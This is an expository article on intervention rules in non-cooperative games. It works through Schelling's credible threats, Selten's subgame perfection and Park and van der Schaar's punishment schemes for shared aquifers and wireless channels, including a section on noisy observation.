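# Steering strategic players by credible punishment: intervention rules in non-cooperative games

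## How a threat can change a game the principal does not play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do as well as on its own choice. Theorists call such a situation a game and the parties its players. A player's payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for that player. A description of a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs that follow from every combination of actions, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize. A game is non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements, as Mäler explained in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 prize. Nothing forces players in such a game to keep their promises.

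Many such games end badly for all the players, and often an outside party, such as a fisheries agency or the operator of a shared network, has a better outcome as its target. This party, called the principal, cannot choose the players' actions, but it can announce in advance how it will respond to each thing it may observe about their behaviour. This plan, called an intervention rule, leaves the players all their original actions but changes their payoffs.

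### Two farms and one aquifer

Suppose two farms pump from the same aquifer, and each can be restrained or greedy. If both are restrained, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are greedy, the water table sinks and each gets 2. If only one is greedy, it gets 4 and its restrained neighbour gets 1.

A farm gets one unit more by pumping greedily, whatever its neighbour does: 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour is restrained, and 2 instead of 1 if the neighbour is greedy. So two farms that each maximise their own payoff both pump greedily and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual greed is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions in which no player gains by changing its own action alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for predicting only Nash equilibria. If everybody believed any other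 prediction, at least one player would prefer to act differently, and the prediction would fail.

Now a principal announces a randomised rule, under which it will watch how much each farm pumps and deduct 2 from a greedy farm's payoff with probability *p*. The farms learn the rule before they choose how much to pump. The table gives one farm's average payoff.

| The farm's choice | Neighbour restrained | Neighbour greedy |
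|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 3 | 1 |
| Greedy, no principal | 4 | 2 |
| Greedy, under the rule | 4 − 2*p* | 2 − 2*p* |
| Greedy, under the rule with *p* = 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

If its neighbour holds back, a farm does better by holding back too when 3 > 4 − 2*p*. If its neighbour is greedy, the farm does better by holding back when 1 > 2 − 2*p*. Both conditions reduce to *p* > 1/2. Above one half, then, holding back is a farm's best choice whatever the other does, and mutual restraint is the only Nash equilibrium. The rule is said to sustain mutual restraint, meaning that this outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game the rule creates. At exactly one half the farms are indifferent, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium, including mutual restraint.

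The threshold is the gain from greed divided by the size of the deduction, here 1/2. A deduction of 4 would lower it to 1/4, and a deduction smaller than 1 would not deter even if it were certain. This assumes that farms judge risks by their average loss, so that a 60 per cent chance of losing 2 counts the same as a sure loss of 1.2. A risk-averse farmer would give way at a lower probability, and a risk-seeking one might give way only at a higher probability.

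The economist Thomas Schelling published the general formula long before anyone wrote about intervention rules. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), prompted largely by nuclear deterrence, assigns a payoff of 0 to complying with a threat, 1 to defying it unpunished, and −X to defying it and being punished. The threat works once the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). For a farm with a restrained neighbour, the corresponding payoffs are 3, 4 and 2, so X is 1 and the probability must exceed one half.

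Deterrence depends entirely on how much more the rule punishes greed than restraint. Suppose the principal deducted 2 with probability *p* from both farms, however they behaved. Greed would then yield 4 − 2*p* and restraint 3 − 2*p*, so greed would still yield one unit more at every *p*. Schelling made the same point about massive retaliation, which may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare one who complies.

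### Threats, promises and what they cost

Schelling used "threat" to mean a declaration that, if the other party misbehaves, one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. He distinguished it from a warning, which only tells the other party what one would want to do anyway. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling the trespasser that one will shoot is, for most people, a threat. The principal's announcement could be either. If the principal kept the 2 it deducted and spent less than that on collecting it, punishing would be profitable and the farms would have no reason to doubt the announcement. We assume instead that the deduction benefits nobody and that each punishment costs the principal 1 in staff time or legal fees, which makes the announcement a threat.

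A promise, like a threat, binds a party to something it may later regret. Schelling observed that a promise must be carried out if it works, whereas a threat must be carried out only if it fails. To obtain restraint from the farms by reward, the principal would have to pay each restrained farm a little more than 1, so more than 2 in all, every season that the scheme worked. A threat that works costs the principal nothing, because no farm is greedy and there is nothing to punish. A larger reward than necessary would waste money, but a larger punishment than necessary adds no expense if the threat works.

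Threats do sometimes fail, though, and Schelling saw that leaving punishment to chance can limit the harm when they do. A message may not arrive, or the threatener may have misjudged what the other party wants. If the chance of failure does not depend on how likely punishment is, a higher probability of punishment only makes failures more harmful, so the best choice is the smallest probability that still deters. Suppose a farm misunderstands the rule in one season out of ten and pumps greedily. Under certain punishment, the farm loses an average of 0.2 a season and the principal loses 0.1. With *p* = 0.6, they lose 0.12 and 0.06, and a farm that understands the rule holds back in either case. Punishing at random thus gives a principal whose only penalty is a deduction of 2 the effect of a smaller one.

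The argument assumes that failures do not depend on the size of the threat, an assumption Schelling called somewhat special. If potential offenders differ by degrees in how much they fear punishment, each increase in *p* deters a few more of them, and the smallest workable probability may no longer be the best.

### After the players have moved

The calculations so far assume that the principal would do what it announced. But once a farm has been greedy, the water is gone and a deduction will not bring it back. Punishing lowers the principal's payoff by 1, and not punishing leaves it unchanged. A principal free to choose will therefore not punish, whether it announced a probability of 0.6 or of 1. The farms can work this out before they pump, so they treat *p* as zero. Both are greedy, and each ends with 2, just as they would without an announcement.

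In *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control*, Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012) reach the same conclusion for a device that polices the users of a communication network. In their model, the manager prefers that the device not intervene, whatever the users have done. If the device could depart from its rule, it would never punish, and users who foresaw this would ignore it. A principal that cares about the players' payoffs has even more reason not to punish, because punishment would hurt the players as well as the principal.

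The threat becomes credible if the principal is committed, meaning that it cannot depart from the announced rule after the players have acted, or has proven unwilling to. Schelling argued that a threatener can gain by giving up this choice. It does not want to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it, but it does want to bind itself, because a threat that others believe seldom needs carrying out. In his words, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." He also advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement about when the threat applies, because once the offence has happened, both sides would like to find a reason why it does not count.

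A randomised rule requires at least as much commitment. The principal has to bind itself to the probability of punishment and then to the result of the draw. After a season in which a farm has been greedy, the principal would prefer a draw that spares the farm, so farms that cannot check the lottery have reason to suspect it. A principal might bind itself through law, reputation or a machine that runs the rule, but that is a separate subject.

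A threat is credible when the players have reason to expect the principal to carry it out, either because the principal has committed to doing so or because punishing will be in the principal's own interest when the time comes.

### Selten's test for empty threats

A Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. If we treat the principal as a third player that can do as it likes after the farms have moved, one Nash equilibrium has the principal planning to deduct 2 from every greedy farm, for certain, while both farms are restrained. Neither farm gains by turning greedy, since it would get 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 3. The principal gains nothing by changing its plan, because the plan is never carried out and so does not affect its payoff. Yet the principal would not inflict the punishment if a farm did turn greedy.

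The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Nash equilibrium requires sensible behaviour only on the equilibrium path, meaning in the events that occur when everyone follows the equilibrium. A threat that works is never carried out, so it lies off that path. The German economist Reinhard Selten closed this loophole with subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every plan must still be worth following at every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects it to reach. (A subgame is the remainder of the game from such a point onwards.) In the farm example, once one farm has been greedy, punishing it would lower the principal's payoff by 1, so the principal does not punish and the plan fails the test. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of this three-party game, the principal never punishes and both farms are greedy.

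Subgame perfection allows threats that the principal has committed itself to carrying out. A committed principal makes its only decision at the start, when it picks the rule, and cannot reconsider later. Restraint under a rule with *p* above one half then passes Selten's test. The same announcement can be empty if the principal still has a choice to make after the farms have pumped.

Selten introduced the idea in 1965, in a German-language study of a market with a few sellers. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) conceded that the original definition did not remove every difficulty about the unreached parts of a game. He gave the name "perfect" to a stricter concept and renamed the older one "subgame perfect". Schelling influenced this work fairly directly. Myerson points to a 1964 paper in which Selten remarked that Schelling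 had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to promises and threats, and that the cooperative game theory of the time had assumed those questions away.

### Intervention rules as a field, and the evidence for them

The study of intervention rules under that name began in engineering. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (Park and van der Schaar, 2008) considers users who share a wireless channel on which two simultaneous transmissions destroy each other. Selfish users are likely to transmit all the time, and then nothing gets through. The paper adds a manager who can "act as the police" by transmitting too, which spoils the channel, when users exceed their target rates. *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) turns this into a general framework and credits a similar idea to earlier work on congestion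 control, in which a scheduler favours slower flows. It also explains that a network manager might choose interference over fines because users may find a way to avoid paying, but cannot escape interference while still using the network. The terms "intervention rule" and "sustain" appear with their present meaning in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications* (Park and van der Schaar, 2011), whose formal model extends the farm example.

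If the farms know the rule, believe it and care about average payoffs, they will hold back once *p* exceeds one half, but real farmers may not meet those conditions. Schelling wrote that assuming rational behaviour makes theory productive, but that the resulting theory may prove to be a good approximation of reality or a caricature.

Sometimes theory cannot even settle what rational players would do. If the principal instead commits to punishing a greedy farm only when the other farm was restrained, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium for *p* above one half. Mutual greed is also an equilibrium, because it now goes unpunished and a farm that switched to restraint alone would drop from 2 to 1. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the farms will settle into. Schelling held that such questions need evidence, and that experimental psychology could supply some of it.

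In a laboratory, the researcher sets the payoffs and the probability of punishment, and can see whether restraint jumps near the predicted threshold or rises gradually. Researchers can also let participants punish at their own expense, and some participants may do so where the theory predicts that nobody will. But the stakes are usually small, and the punisher's authority lasts about an hour. Field trials and enforcement records involve people with a livelihood or a licence to lose, and authorities with budgets and superiors. In these settings, researchers largely have to guess the payoffs and the probability of punishment that offenders expect, which matters more to offenders' choices than the true probability. Agencies also tend to send inspectors where violations are worst, so a raw comparison between places with more and less enforcement can make enforcement look useless or even harmful.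 Assigning enforcement at random avoids this last problem, but researchers still have to guess what offenders believe.

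## Rules that punish when actions are fully observed

The two farms had only two choices each, and their principal had one deduction of fixed size. Most shared resources allow finer choices, such as how many hours to pump or how heavily to use a radio channel, and a principal can usually vary the severity of its punishment. Park and van der Schaar built a general model for such cases. In its simplest version, the principal sees exactly what every player did, so it never punishes a compliant player by mistake. This version can be used to work out which outcomes a principal can bring about and how much punishment capacity it needs.

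### The intervention game

The principal first chooses an intervention rule *f* and announces it to the players, who then choose their actions simultaneously. The principal observes a signal, which in this version is the complete list of actions, and responds as *f* prescribes. Everyone's payoff depends on the players' actions and the principal's response.

The rule *f* is a function that takes the list of actions, *a*, and returns a response, *f*(*a*). Because the principal commits to the rule in advance, its response can be included in the players' payoffs. If player *i* gets *u*ᵢ(*r*, *a*) when the players choose *a* and the principal responds with *r*, then under the rule player *i* gets *u*ᵢ(*f*(*a*), *a*). Each rule therefore creates its own game among the players alone, and it sustains an outcome *a*\* if *a*\* is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

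The principal has a payoff too, for instance the average of the players' payoffs. An intervention equilibrium is a rule, together with an outcome it sustains, that gives the principal at least as high a payoff as any other such pair. Park and van der Schaar prove that at least one exists in every game with finitely many actions and signals.

The definition is optimistic because it judges a rule that sustains several outcomes by the one best for the principal. Park and van der Schaar defend this by arguing that the principal can recommend an outcome when it announces the rule. The recommendation makes that outcome a focal point, meaning that players expect each other to choose it because it stands out. Their 2010 framework paper also describes a more cautious principal, which would judge each rule by the worst outcome it sustains.

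### The extreme rule

To find out whether it can sustain a target outcome *a*\*, a principal only has to examine one of the infinitely many rules it could choose, called the extreme rule. This result assumes that no intervention is best for every player and for the principal, whatever the players have done. Under the extreme rule, the principal intervenes only if exactly one player has departed from the target, and it then responds in whatever way hurts that player most.

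Suppose that some rule *f* sustains *a*\*, and consider a player who thinks of departing while the others stay put. Three comparisons show that the extreme rule sustains *a*\* as well:

1. If the player stays, it does at least as well under the extreme rule as under *f*, because the extreme rule means no intervention at the target, and no response suits the player better.
2. Under *f*, the player does at least as well by staying as by departing, because *f* sustains *a*\*.
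3. If the player departs, it does at least as well under *f* as under the extreme rule, which answers a lone departure with the worst response available.

For the player, staying under the extreme rule is at least as good as staying under *f*, which is at least as good as departing under *f*, which is at least as good as departing under the extreme rule. The player therefore has no reason to depart under the extreme rule. So if the extreme rule fails to sustain an outcome, every other rule fails too.

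The principal can therefore check outcomes instead of searching over rules. An outcome passes if each player's payoff there, without punishment, is at least the most that player could get by deviating and receiving the harshest punishment. Among the outcomes that pass, the principal picks the one it likes best when it does not intervene.

When players choose the target actions, the rule prescribes no response, so the punishment goes unused. A principal whose ideal outcome passes the check therefore does as well as if it could dictate everyone's actions. This result depends on exact observation, because with noisy signals the rule sometimes punishes players who complied.

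### Two players on one channel

Suppose two players share a wireless channel and each chooses how heavily to use it. Service quality is 12 minus their total use, and each player's payoff is the quality times its own use. If each uses 3, quality is 6 and each gets 18. No pair of choices gives a higher combined payoff, because a total use of *T* yields (12 − *T*) × *T*, which peaks at *T* = 6.

Without a principal, (3, 3) does not last. If one player stays at 3, the other gets (9 − *x*) × *x* by using *x*, which peaks at 20.25 when *x* = 4.5. The first player then has reason to adjust as well. The adjustments end at (4, 4), where each player's use is the best reply to the other's and each gets 16. This is Cournot's model of two competing firms, with production costs set to zero. There is also a useless equilibrium in which both use 12, because quality is then zero and neither player can raise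 it alone.

If the principal can also transmit on the channel, sending at level *r* lowers the quality by *r* for everyone. A player who deviates alone from (3, 3) to *x* then gets (9 − *r* − *x*) × *x*, which is at most ((9 − *r*)/2)². This maximum falls to 18, each player's payoff at (3, 3), when *r* = 9 − 6√2, or about 0.51. The principal can therefore sustain (3, 3), where the players use a total of 6 units, if it can add about 0.51 units of interference.

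A principal with a maximum of 0.1 cannot sustain (3, 3), but it can sustain about 3.57 each, which gives each player a payoff of 17.35. That is two thirds of the possible improvement with a fifth of the capacity that (3, 3) requires. A small threat is enough near (4, 4) because a player gains very little by departing. A principal able to add 12 units can reduce the quality to zero whatever the players do, so it can sustain every outcome, including the one where a single player uses 6 and the other uses nothing.

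### What happens with more players

Suppose instead that there are *N* players and that quality is *q* minus *b* times total use. The best symmetric outcome has each player use *q*/2*Nb*, and the principal can sustain it only if its capacity is at least

(√*N* − 1)² *q* / 2*Nb*.

The table gives the figures for *q* = 12 and *b* = 1.

| Players | Payoff each, no principal | Payoff each, best outcome | Capacity needed |
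|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.44 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.36 | 4.86 |

The required capacity rises with the number of players, but ever more slowly, and it never exceeds 6, the players' total use at the best outcome. In a large group, the other players use nearly 6 and leave a quality of about 6 for the last player. If that player deviates by using 3 units, it gets about 9, whereas its payoff at the best outcome is close to zero. To deter this, the principal must be able to destroy almost all of the remaining quality, but no more. Each player's payoff from restraint, relative to unpunished play, grows without limit as the group grows, and with 100 players it is about 25 times as large.

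The formula covers one departure at a time. It does not tell the principal what it would need if many players departed at once.

### Other equilibria under the same rules

A principal can sustain an outcome with the extreme rule, but the rule does not guarantee that the players will choose it. Suppose the principal announces the extreme rule for (3, 3) and both players use 4 anyway. The rule prescribes no punishment because both players have deviated. Each player's best reply to 4 is still 4, and returning to 3 would make the other player a lone deviator and bring interference onto the channel they share. So (4, 4) remains an equilibrium, and each player still gets 16, as they did without the principal. The same problem arose with the two farms when the principal punished greed only if the neighbour was restrained.

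Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, close this gap with a variant that responds as harshly as possible to any departure, whether by one player or several. The earlier proof still holds because the variant treats lone deviators in the same way. The variant also deals better with collusion. With three players, each uses 2 at the target and gets 12. Two of them could agree to use 2.5 each and get 12.5 each, and the rule that punishes only lone deviators would not punish them. The variant would bring their payoffs below 12 each.

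However, the variant has a bad equilibrium of its own. Once both players have left the target, neither can end the punishment by returning alone, so each treats the interference as fixed and best-responds to it. With a capacity of 0.51, they settle at about (3.83, 3.83) and the principal's transmitter stays on. Each gets 14.66, less than the 16 it would get without a principal. More capacity makes this worse. With 6 units, the players would settle at 2 each and get 4 each. Schelling's point that an excessive threat does no harm if it works still holds, but here the same threat can fail in equilibrium.

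Park and van der Schaar reply that the players have a reason to select the target because it is better for everybody, though they grant that the players may in principle settle on any equilibrium. The reply is plausible for two players who hear the principal's recommendation before they start. It is weaker for a large group already accustomed to heavy use, where nobody gains by being the first to cut back.

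### Punishment in proportion to the departure

The second weakness of extreme rules is that they punish even small mistakes at full capacity. If a player uses 3.1 when it meant to use 3 and the principal's capacity is 0.51, that player gets 16.69 and the other player, which made no mistake, gets 16.16. With a capacity of 12, both get nothing.

A gentler rule makes the response grow with the size of the departure. Park and van der Schaar call such rules affine. In the two-player channel, the principal adds interference equal to the amount by which total use exceeds 6, up to its capacity. If one player uses 3 + *d* while the other stays at 3, the excess lowers the quality by *d* and the principal lowers it by *d* again. The player gets (6 − 2*d*) × (3 + *d*), which is 18 − 2*d*². Any increase above 3 therefore reduces its payoff, but only slightly if the increase is small.

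The right rate is a player's marginal gain from higher use at the target divided by its marginal loss from more interference. Here both are 3 per unit, so the rate is 1. A player needs a higher rate if it gains more by departing from the target or if interference hardly affects it.

The affine rule needs no more capacity than the extreme one in this example. A maximum of 0.51 is enough to sustain (3, 3), because a player who departs far enough to exhaust the principal's capacity faces the same punishment under either rule. The next table compares the three rules at that capacity.

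| Rule | Another equilibrium | Payoff each there | Payoffs after a slip to 3.1 (slipping player, neighbour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only a lone deviator | (4, 4) | 16 | 16.69, 16.16 |
| Punish any departure fully | (3.83, 3.83) | 14.66 | 16.69, 16.16 |
| Punish in proportion | (3.83, 3.83) | 14.66 | 17.98, 17.40 |

At such a low capacity, the affine rule also lets the players get stuck at a bad equilibrium, (3.83, 3.83), where the principal is already interfering as much as it can and a small reduction by one player does not lower the interference. Raising the capacity above about 0.82 units solves the problem, because a player at the bad equilibrium can then gain by cutting its use enough to reduce the interference. With that capacity, the target is the only equilibrium in which anyone gets a positive payoff. More capacity would not solve the problem under the second rule in the table.

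### Making the target the only equilibrium

*Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) works out this last point in detail for a network in which each player is a transmitter paired with its own receiver and chooses a transmitting power up to some maximum. Each player wants a high ratio, at its receiver, of its own signal to everything else that arrives there: other players' signals, background noise and whatever the principal sends. More power always improves a player's ratio, so without punishment everyone transmits at the maximum.

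The principal measures each player's power and transmits in proportion to the departures from the target, with a separate rate for each player. With enough capacity, it can sustain any target in which every player has positive power. It cannot sustain a target of zero for any player, because that player would get some signal through by transmitting and none by staying silent.

Suppose two players each have a maximum power of 10, signal strengths are equal everywhere, the noise level is 0.2, and the principal wants both players at 5 to protect a neighbouring network. The formulas of Xiao and colleagues then require a capacity of 5.2. But with only that capacity, it is also an equilibrium for both players to use full power. In that equilibrium the principal transmits at its limit, and each player's ratio of signal to interference plus noise is 0.65, compared with 0.98 without a principal.

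The principal can rule out the full-power equilibrium by treating the players unequally. It sets the first player's intervention rate so high that cutting back is that player's best choice even if the second stays at full power. Given that the first will cut back, a lower rate is enough for the second. The same reasoning extends to more players, and full power is no longer an equilibrium because the first player would deviate from it. This method requires more intervention capacity. In this example, the sufficient condition of Xiao and colleagues requires about 20.6, four times as much as sustaining the target alone. Simulations show that their condition is fairly close to the actual minimum.

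Extreme rules, which answer every departure from the target with full power, cannot make the target the only equilibrium at any capacity. The outcome in which every player chooses its maximum action is always an equilibrium too, and it is the only other one possible. It persists because one player's return to its target does not bring the others back, so the punishment continues.

A principal that measures only the total power reaching its own receiver needs no more capacity to sustain a target than one that observes each player's power. But it must punish everyone at a single rate, high enough for the player who is hardest to restrain. That rate is higher than necessary for the other players, so the rule can also sustain other divisions of the same total. In the two-player channel, a principal that adds two units of interference for each unit of excess, and has capacity to spare, sustains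 every split of a total power of 6 in which both players use at least 2. Xiao and colleagues show that when three or more players have to cut back, a rule of this kind based on total power can almost never make the target the only equilibrium.

### Moving towards the target in steps

A principal short of capacity can instead get the players to lower their power gradually. At each step it announces an intermediate target and the corresponding rates, and each player picks its best reply to what the others did in the previous step. Xiao and colleagues find that, with ample capacity, players reach a target in at most two steps if their proportional cuts add up to less than 1. If two players each halve their power, their cuts add up to exactly 1, so a single target just misses this condition.

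For larger cuts, the principal needs intermediate targets, each close enough to the last. In simulations with five players, one stayed at full power and the other four had to come down to a tenth of it, so the cuts added up to 3.6 times full power. With targets spaced as widely as possible, the players reached the final target in five steps. This took much less capacity than is required by Xiao and colleagues' condition for making the final target the only equilibrium from the start. When capacity was limited, their spacing method needed roughly half as many steps as a geometric series of targets.

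The procedure assumes short-sighted players. The model does not account for players who might hold out at the beginning because they expect each concession to bring a stricter target.

In simulations of a network of two pairs, with one transmitter close to the other pair's receiver, the best outcome that punishment can sustain doubled the combined data rate at every distance Xiao and colleagues tried. The worse-off player's rate also rose a good deal in most positions. The exception was the symmetric layout, where full power by both players was already the best outcome for the worse-off one. The simulations assume players who maximise exactly, so they show what the rule could achieve, not how people or devices would react to it.

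### Pricing, repeated play and private advice

A principal could also charge for use. On the two-player channel, a charge of 3 payoff units per unit of use would make 3 the best reply to 3, because a player at the target gains that much per unit from a little extra use. Players might avoid paying, and Park and van der Schaar point out that the principal must also know how much money each player would give up for a better connection. However, a charge moves money from one party to another, while interference destroys value whenever the principal uses it. Pricing may also cope better with errors. Intervention suffers when the principal misreads what the players did, and *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) found that with noisy observation, intervention's performance falls considerably as the number of players grows.

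Players who meet repeatedly can discipline each other without a principal. Each can threaten to return to 4 permanently if the other exceeds 3. A player who deviates then gets 20.25 once and 16 in every later round, instead of 18 throughout. The threat works if players value a payoff in the next round at 53 per cent or more of the same payoff now. This closely resembles the use of extreme rules, because the theory of repeated games also tests an outcome by attaching the worst available punishment to a deviation. But the players must carry out the punishment themselves, so it has to be in their interest to do so. They must also meet often, remember what happened and care enough about the future. None of these conditions holds in a mobile network whose users come and go. A principal can discipline players who meet only once, if one exists and the players believe its threats.

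The third alternative uses only advice. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and each player finds it best to follow the advice. This can help players who want to coordinate, such as two drivers who need to agree on who goes first. It does not help the two farms, because a farm gains one unit more by being greedy whatever its neighbour does, so it would not follow advice to hold back. Park and van der Schaar conclude that advice is more useful for coordination than for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. They leave combining private advice with punishment to later work.

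### What the principal has to know about the players

The claim that the principal need not know how players value their connection rests on a property of Nash equilibrium. Whether a player gains by deviating depends only on which of two results it prefers, not on how strongly. If a data rate of 18 units is better than anything a deviator could get, it is still better for a player who cares about the square root of the data rate, or about any other quantity that always rises with it. A rule that works through the data rate itself therefore needs no adjustment, but a price does, because holding a player at 3 takes twice the charge if that player would pay twice as much for the same rate.

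The argument holds when punishment is certain but fails when it is randomised. Suppose the principal shuts the channel down completely with probability *p* after a departure from (3, 3). A player who cares about its average data rate does not deviate once *p* exceeds 11 per cent. The threshold is 6 per cent for a player who cares about the average square root of the rate, and 21 per cent for one who cares about the average square. A principal that randomises therefore needs to know how players weigh a small certain gain against a large possible loss.

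The argument also requires that players care about only one thing. Battery-powered players may care about the energy they spend as well as their signal, and Xiao and colleagues say their method then applies only if the principal knows those preferences. Canzian and colleagues study data streams that share a server, where each player weighs speed against delay, and delay matters far more for a video call than for a file download. The more weight a player puts on speed, the stronger the punishment has to be. The principal needs only rough knowledge of these weights, since a rule strict enough for the player who might value speed most will also restrain the others.

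Choosing the target is harder. Park and van der Schaar concede in a footnote that the principal must know the players' preferences if the best outcome depends on them. On the two-player channel, (3, 3) is best because the principal wants the highest total data rate. If it cared about the players' satisfaction instead, and one player valued speed much more than the other, it might prefer a different target.

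Even a principal that cares only about physical quantities has to measure them. Xiao and colleagues describe how it could learn signal strengths and noise levels without the players' help, by raising one player's rate until the total power drops, which shows when that player gives in. They assume that nobody misbehaves on purpose during the measurement, although the players have an incentive to appear harder to restrain than they are.

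Canzian and colleagues study a principal who asks each player how much it cares about speed, recommends an action, and threatens to punish anyone who ignores the recommendation. The threat makes players follow the recommendation, but they can still gain by lying in their reports. The best outcome gives a player less than it would like, so a player who slightly overstates its need gets a slightly higher recommendation, follows it and escapes punishment. The principal could remove the temptation by giving less to those who report a high need, but then players whose need really is high get too little. If the possible levels of need lie close enough together, no scheme of reports, recommendations and threats achieves the best outcome. In their simulations, the reports were more useful when there were few players. With eight or more, the principal did better to ignore the reports and set one common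 target, because it could predict the mix of needs in a larger group well enough without asking.

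## Random punishment when actions are seen imperfectly

Suppose the principal in the farm example estimates pumping from satellite images. It flags nine in ten greedy farms but also one in ten restrained farms, and deducts 2 from a flagged farm with probability *p*, as before. A restrained farm now loses 0.2*p* a season on average and a greedy farm loses 1.8*p*, a difference of 1.6*p*. Greed still brings in one extra unit, so *p* must be at least 0.625 to deter it, compared with 0.5 when the principal saw everything. The rule with *p* = 0.6, which restrained both farms in the first example, no longer works.

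At 0.625 both farms can hold back, but each season the principal deducts 2 from one restrained farm in sixteen on average, so each farm averages 2.875 instead of 3. Schelling's point that a successful threat costs nothing assumes that the principal sees actions exactly. With noise, the principal expects to lose something from punishment every season, even when the threat works.

If the rule works, the principal knows that the flagged farms it punishes held back. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture (Holmström, 2016), describes the same oddity in employment contracts, where a principal pays an agent according to a noisy result. The best contract cuts pay after results that are more probable under slack work than under hard work, as if the principal were inferring what the agent did. Yet the principal already knows that the agent worked hard, because the contract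 made that the agent's best choice. The prospect of a pay cut influences the agent beforehand, when the agent decides how hard to work. Similarly, if the principal pardoned every farm it knew to be innocent, it would pardon all of them, and both would go back to pumping greedily. The principal must therefore commit to punishing players it knows have complied.

### Why the ideal is out of reach

The ideal is the best payoff the principal could get by dictating the players' actions. Park and van der Schaar prove that noise makes this ideal unattainable if the players would not reach it without punishment. Their result assumes that the numbers of actions, signals and responses are finite, that every signal can occur whatever the players do, and that the principal always strictly prefers not to intervene.

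To prove this, suppose some rule reached the ideal. If the principal removed the rule's punishments and the players kept their actions, the principal's payoff could not rise, because nothing beats the ideal. But every signal sometimes occurs and the principal dislikes intervening, so removing any punishment would raise its payoff. The rule therefore contains no punishments, and the players reach the ideal without them, which contradicts the last assumption.

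Much depends on the assumption that every signal can occur whatever the players do. Holmström describes a case in which it fails. The agent's result is its effort plus a random bonus between 0 and 1, so a result below the target effort proves that the agent slacked. The principal can punish such results severely without ever punishing a diligent agent. A water meter that overstates pumping by 0 to 10 units would work similarly. A restrained farm that pumps 100 units gets a reading between 100 and 110, and a greedy farm that pumps 105 gets one between 105 and 115. If all errors are equally likely, half the greedy farm's readings exceed 110 and none of the restrained farm's do. A penalty of a little more than twice the gain from greed, charged only above 110, then deters greed and never falls on a restrained farm. Noise therefore rules out the ideal only when a compliant player could produce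 any reading that a cheat could.

### Two players and a noisy measure of quality

The theorem does not give the size of the loss. Park and van der Schaar examine it in an example with two players who share a wireless network. Each player chooses light use (1) or heavy use (1.19), and its payoff is the quality of the service multiplied by its own use. Quality is either good (5) or bad (1). The probability of good quality is 0.8 if one player is a heavy user and 0.65 if both are. If both are light users, the probability varies by case and is 0.96 in the first. The principal sees only the quality and can respond only by shutting off the service, which leaves both players with nothing.

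Without punishment this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players are restrained, average quality is 4.84 and each gets 4.84. If only one turns to heavy use, that player gets 1.19 × 4.2, or about 5.00. If both do, each gets 1.19 × 3.6, or about 4.28.

Suppose the principal shuts off the service with probability *s* after bad quality and never after good quality. If both players are restrained, bad quality occurs 4 per cent of the time and the lost service is worth 1 to each, so each gets 4.84 − 0.04*s*. If one player uses the service heavily, bad quality occurs 20 per cent of the time and the lost service is worth 1.19 to that player, who gets 4.998 − 0.238*s*. These payoffs are equal when 0.198*s* = 0.158, so *s* is about 0.80. Restraint and heavy use then both yield 4.81, so neither player gains by abandoning restraint.

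The principal thus recovers almost all of the difference between 4.28 and 4.84. Each player still loses 0.03, an amount that depends on how strongly the signal separates compliance from cheating. The likelihood ratio measures this separation. It is the probability of bad quality when one player cheats divided by its probability when nobody does, here 0.2/0.04 = 5. Each player's loss is the gain from cheating divided by (1.19 × 5 − 1), or 0.158/4.95. As the probability of good quality when nobody cheats approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit and the loss approaches 0.

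If that chance falls to 0.94, the two payoffs become 4.76 − 0.06*s* and 4.998 − 0.238*s*. They are equal only at *s* = 1.34, which is impossible because *s* is a probability. Even if the principal shuts off the service after every bad signal, a restrained player gets 4.70 and a lone heavy user gets 4.76. Shutting it off after good signals too would cut both payoffs by the same percentage, so heavy use would still give the higher payoff unless both were zero. The principal cannot sustain mutual restraint at any positive payoff once the chance falls below 0.952.

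It can still sustain a mixed target, in which each player randomises between light and heavy use. If the principal shuts off the service after every bad signal, the payoffs are as follows.

| The player's use | Other restrained | Other heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 4.70 | 4.00 |
| Heavy | 4.76 | 3.87 |

A player does better with heavy use if the other player's use is light, and better with light use if the other's is heavy. The two choices do equally well when the other player chooses light use with probability 0.69. If both players use this probability, each has an expected payoff of about 4.48.

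The reason is that cheating is easier to detect when the principal lets the players use the service heavily some of the time. Heavy use is worth 19 per cent more than light use when quality is good, so a player is deterred from switching to it only if the switch cuts the chance of good quality by at least 16 per cent. When the other player uses the service lightly, the switch lowers that chance from 0.94 to 0.8, a cut of 15 per cent, which is too small. When the other player already uses it heavily, the switch lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.65, a cut of 19 per cent, which is enough.

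At 0.90, the same method requires each player to be a heavy user about two thirds of the time. Quality is then often bad, and every bad signal ends the service. Each player averages 4.17, less than the 4.28 each gets when the principal does nothing, so the best rule is never to punish.

| Chance of good quality if both are restrained | Ideal payoff | Best rule | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 4.84 | Both restrained; shut off with probability 0.80 after bad quality | 4.81 |
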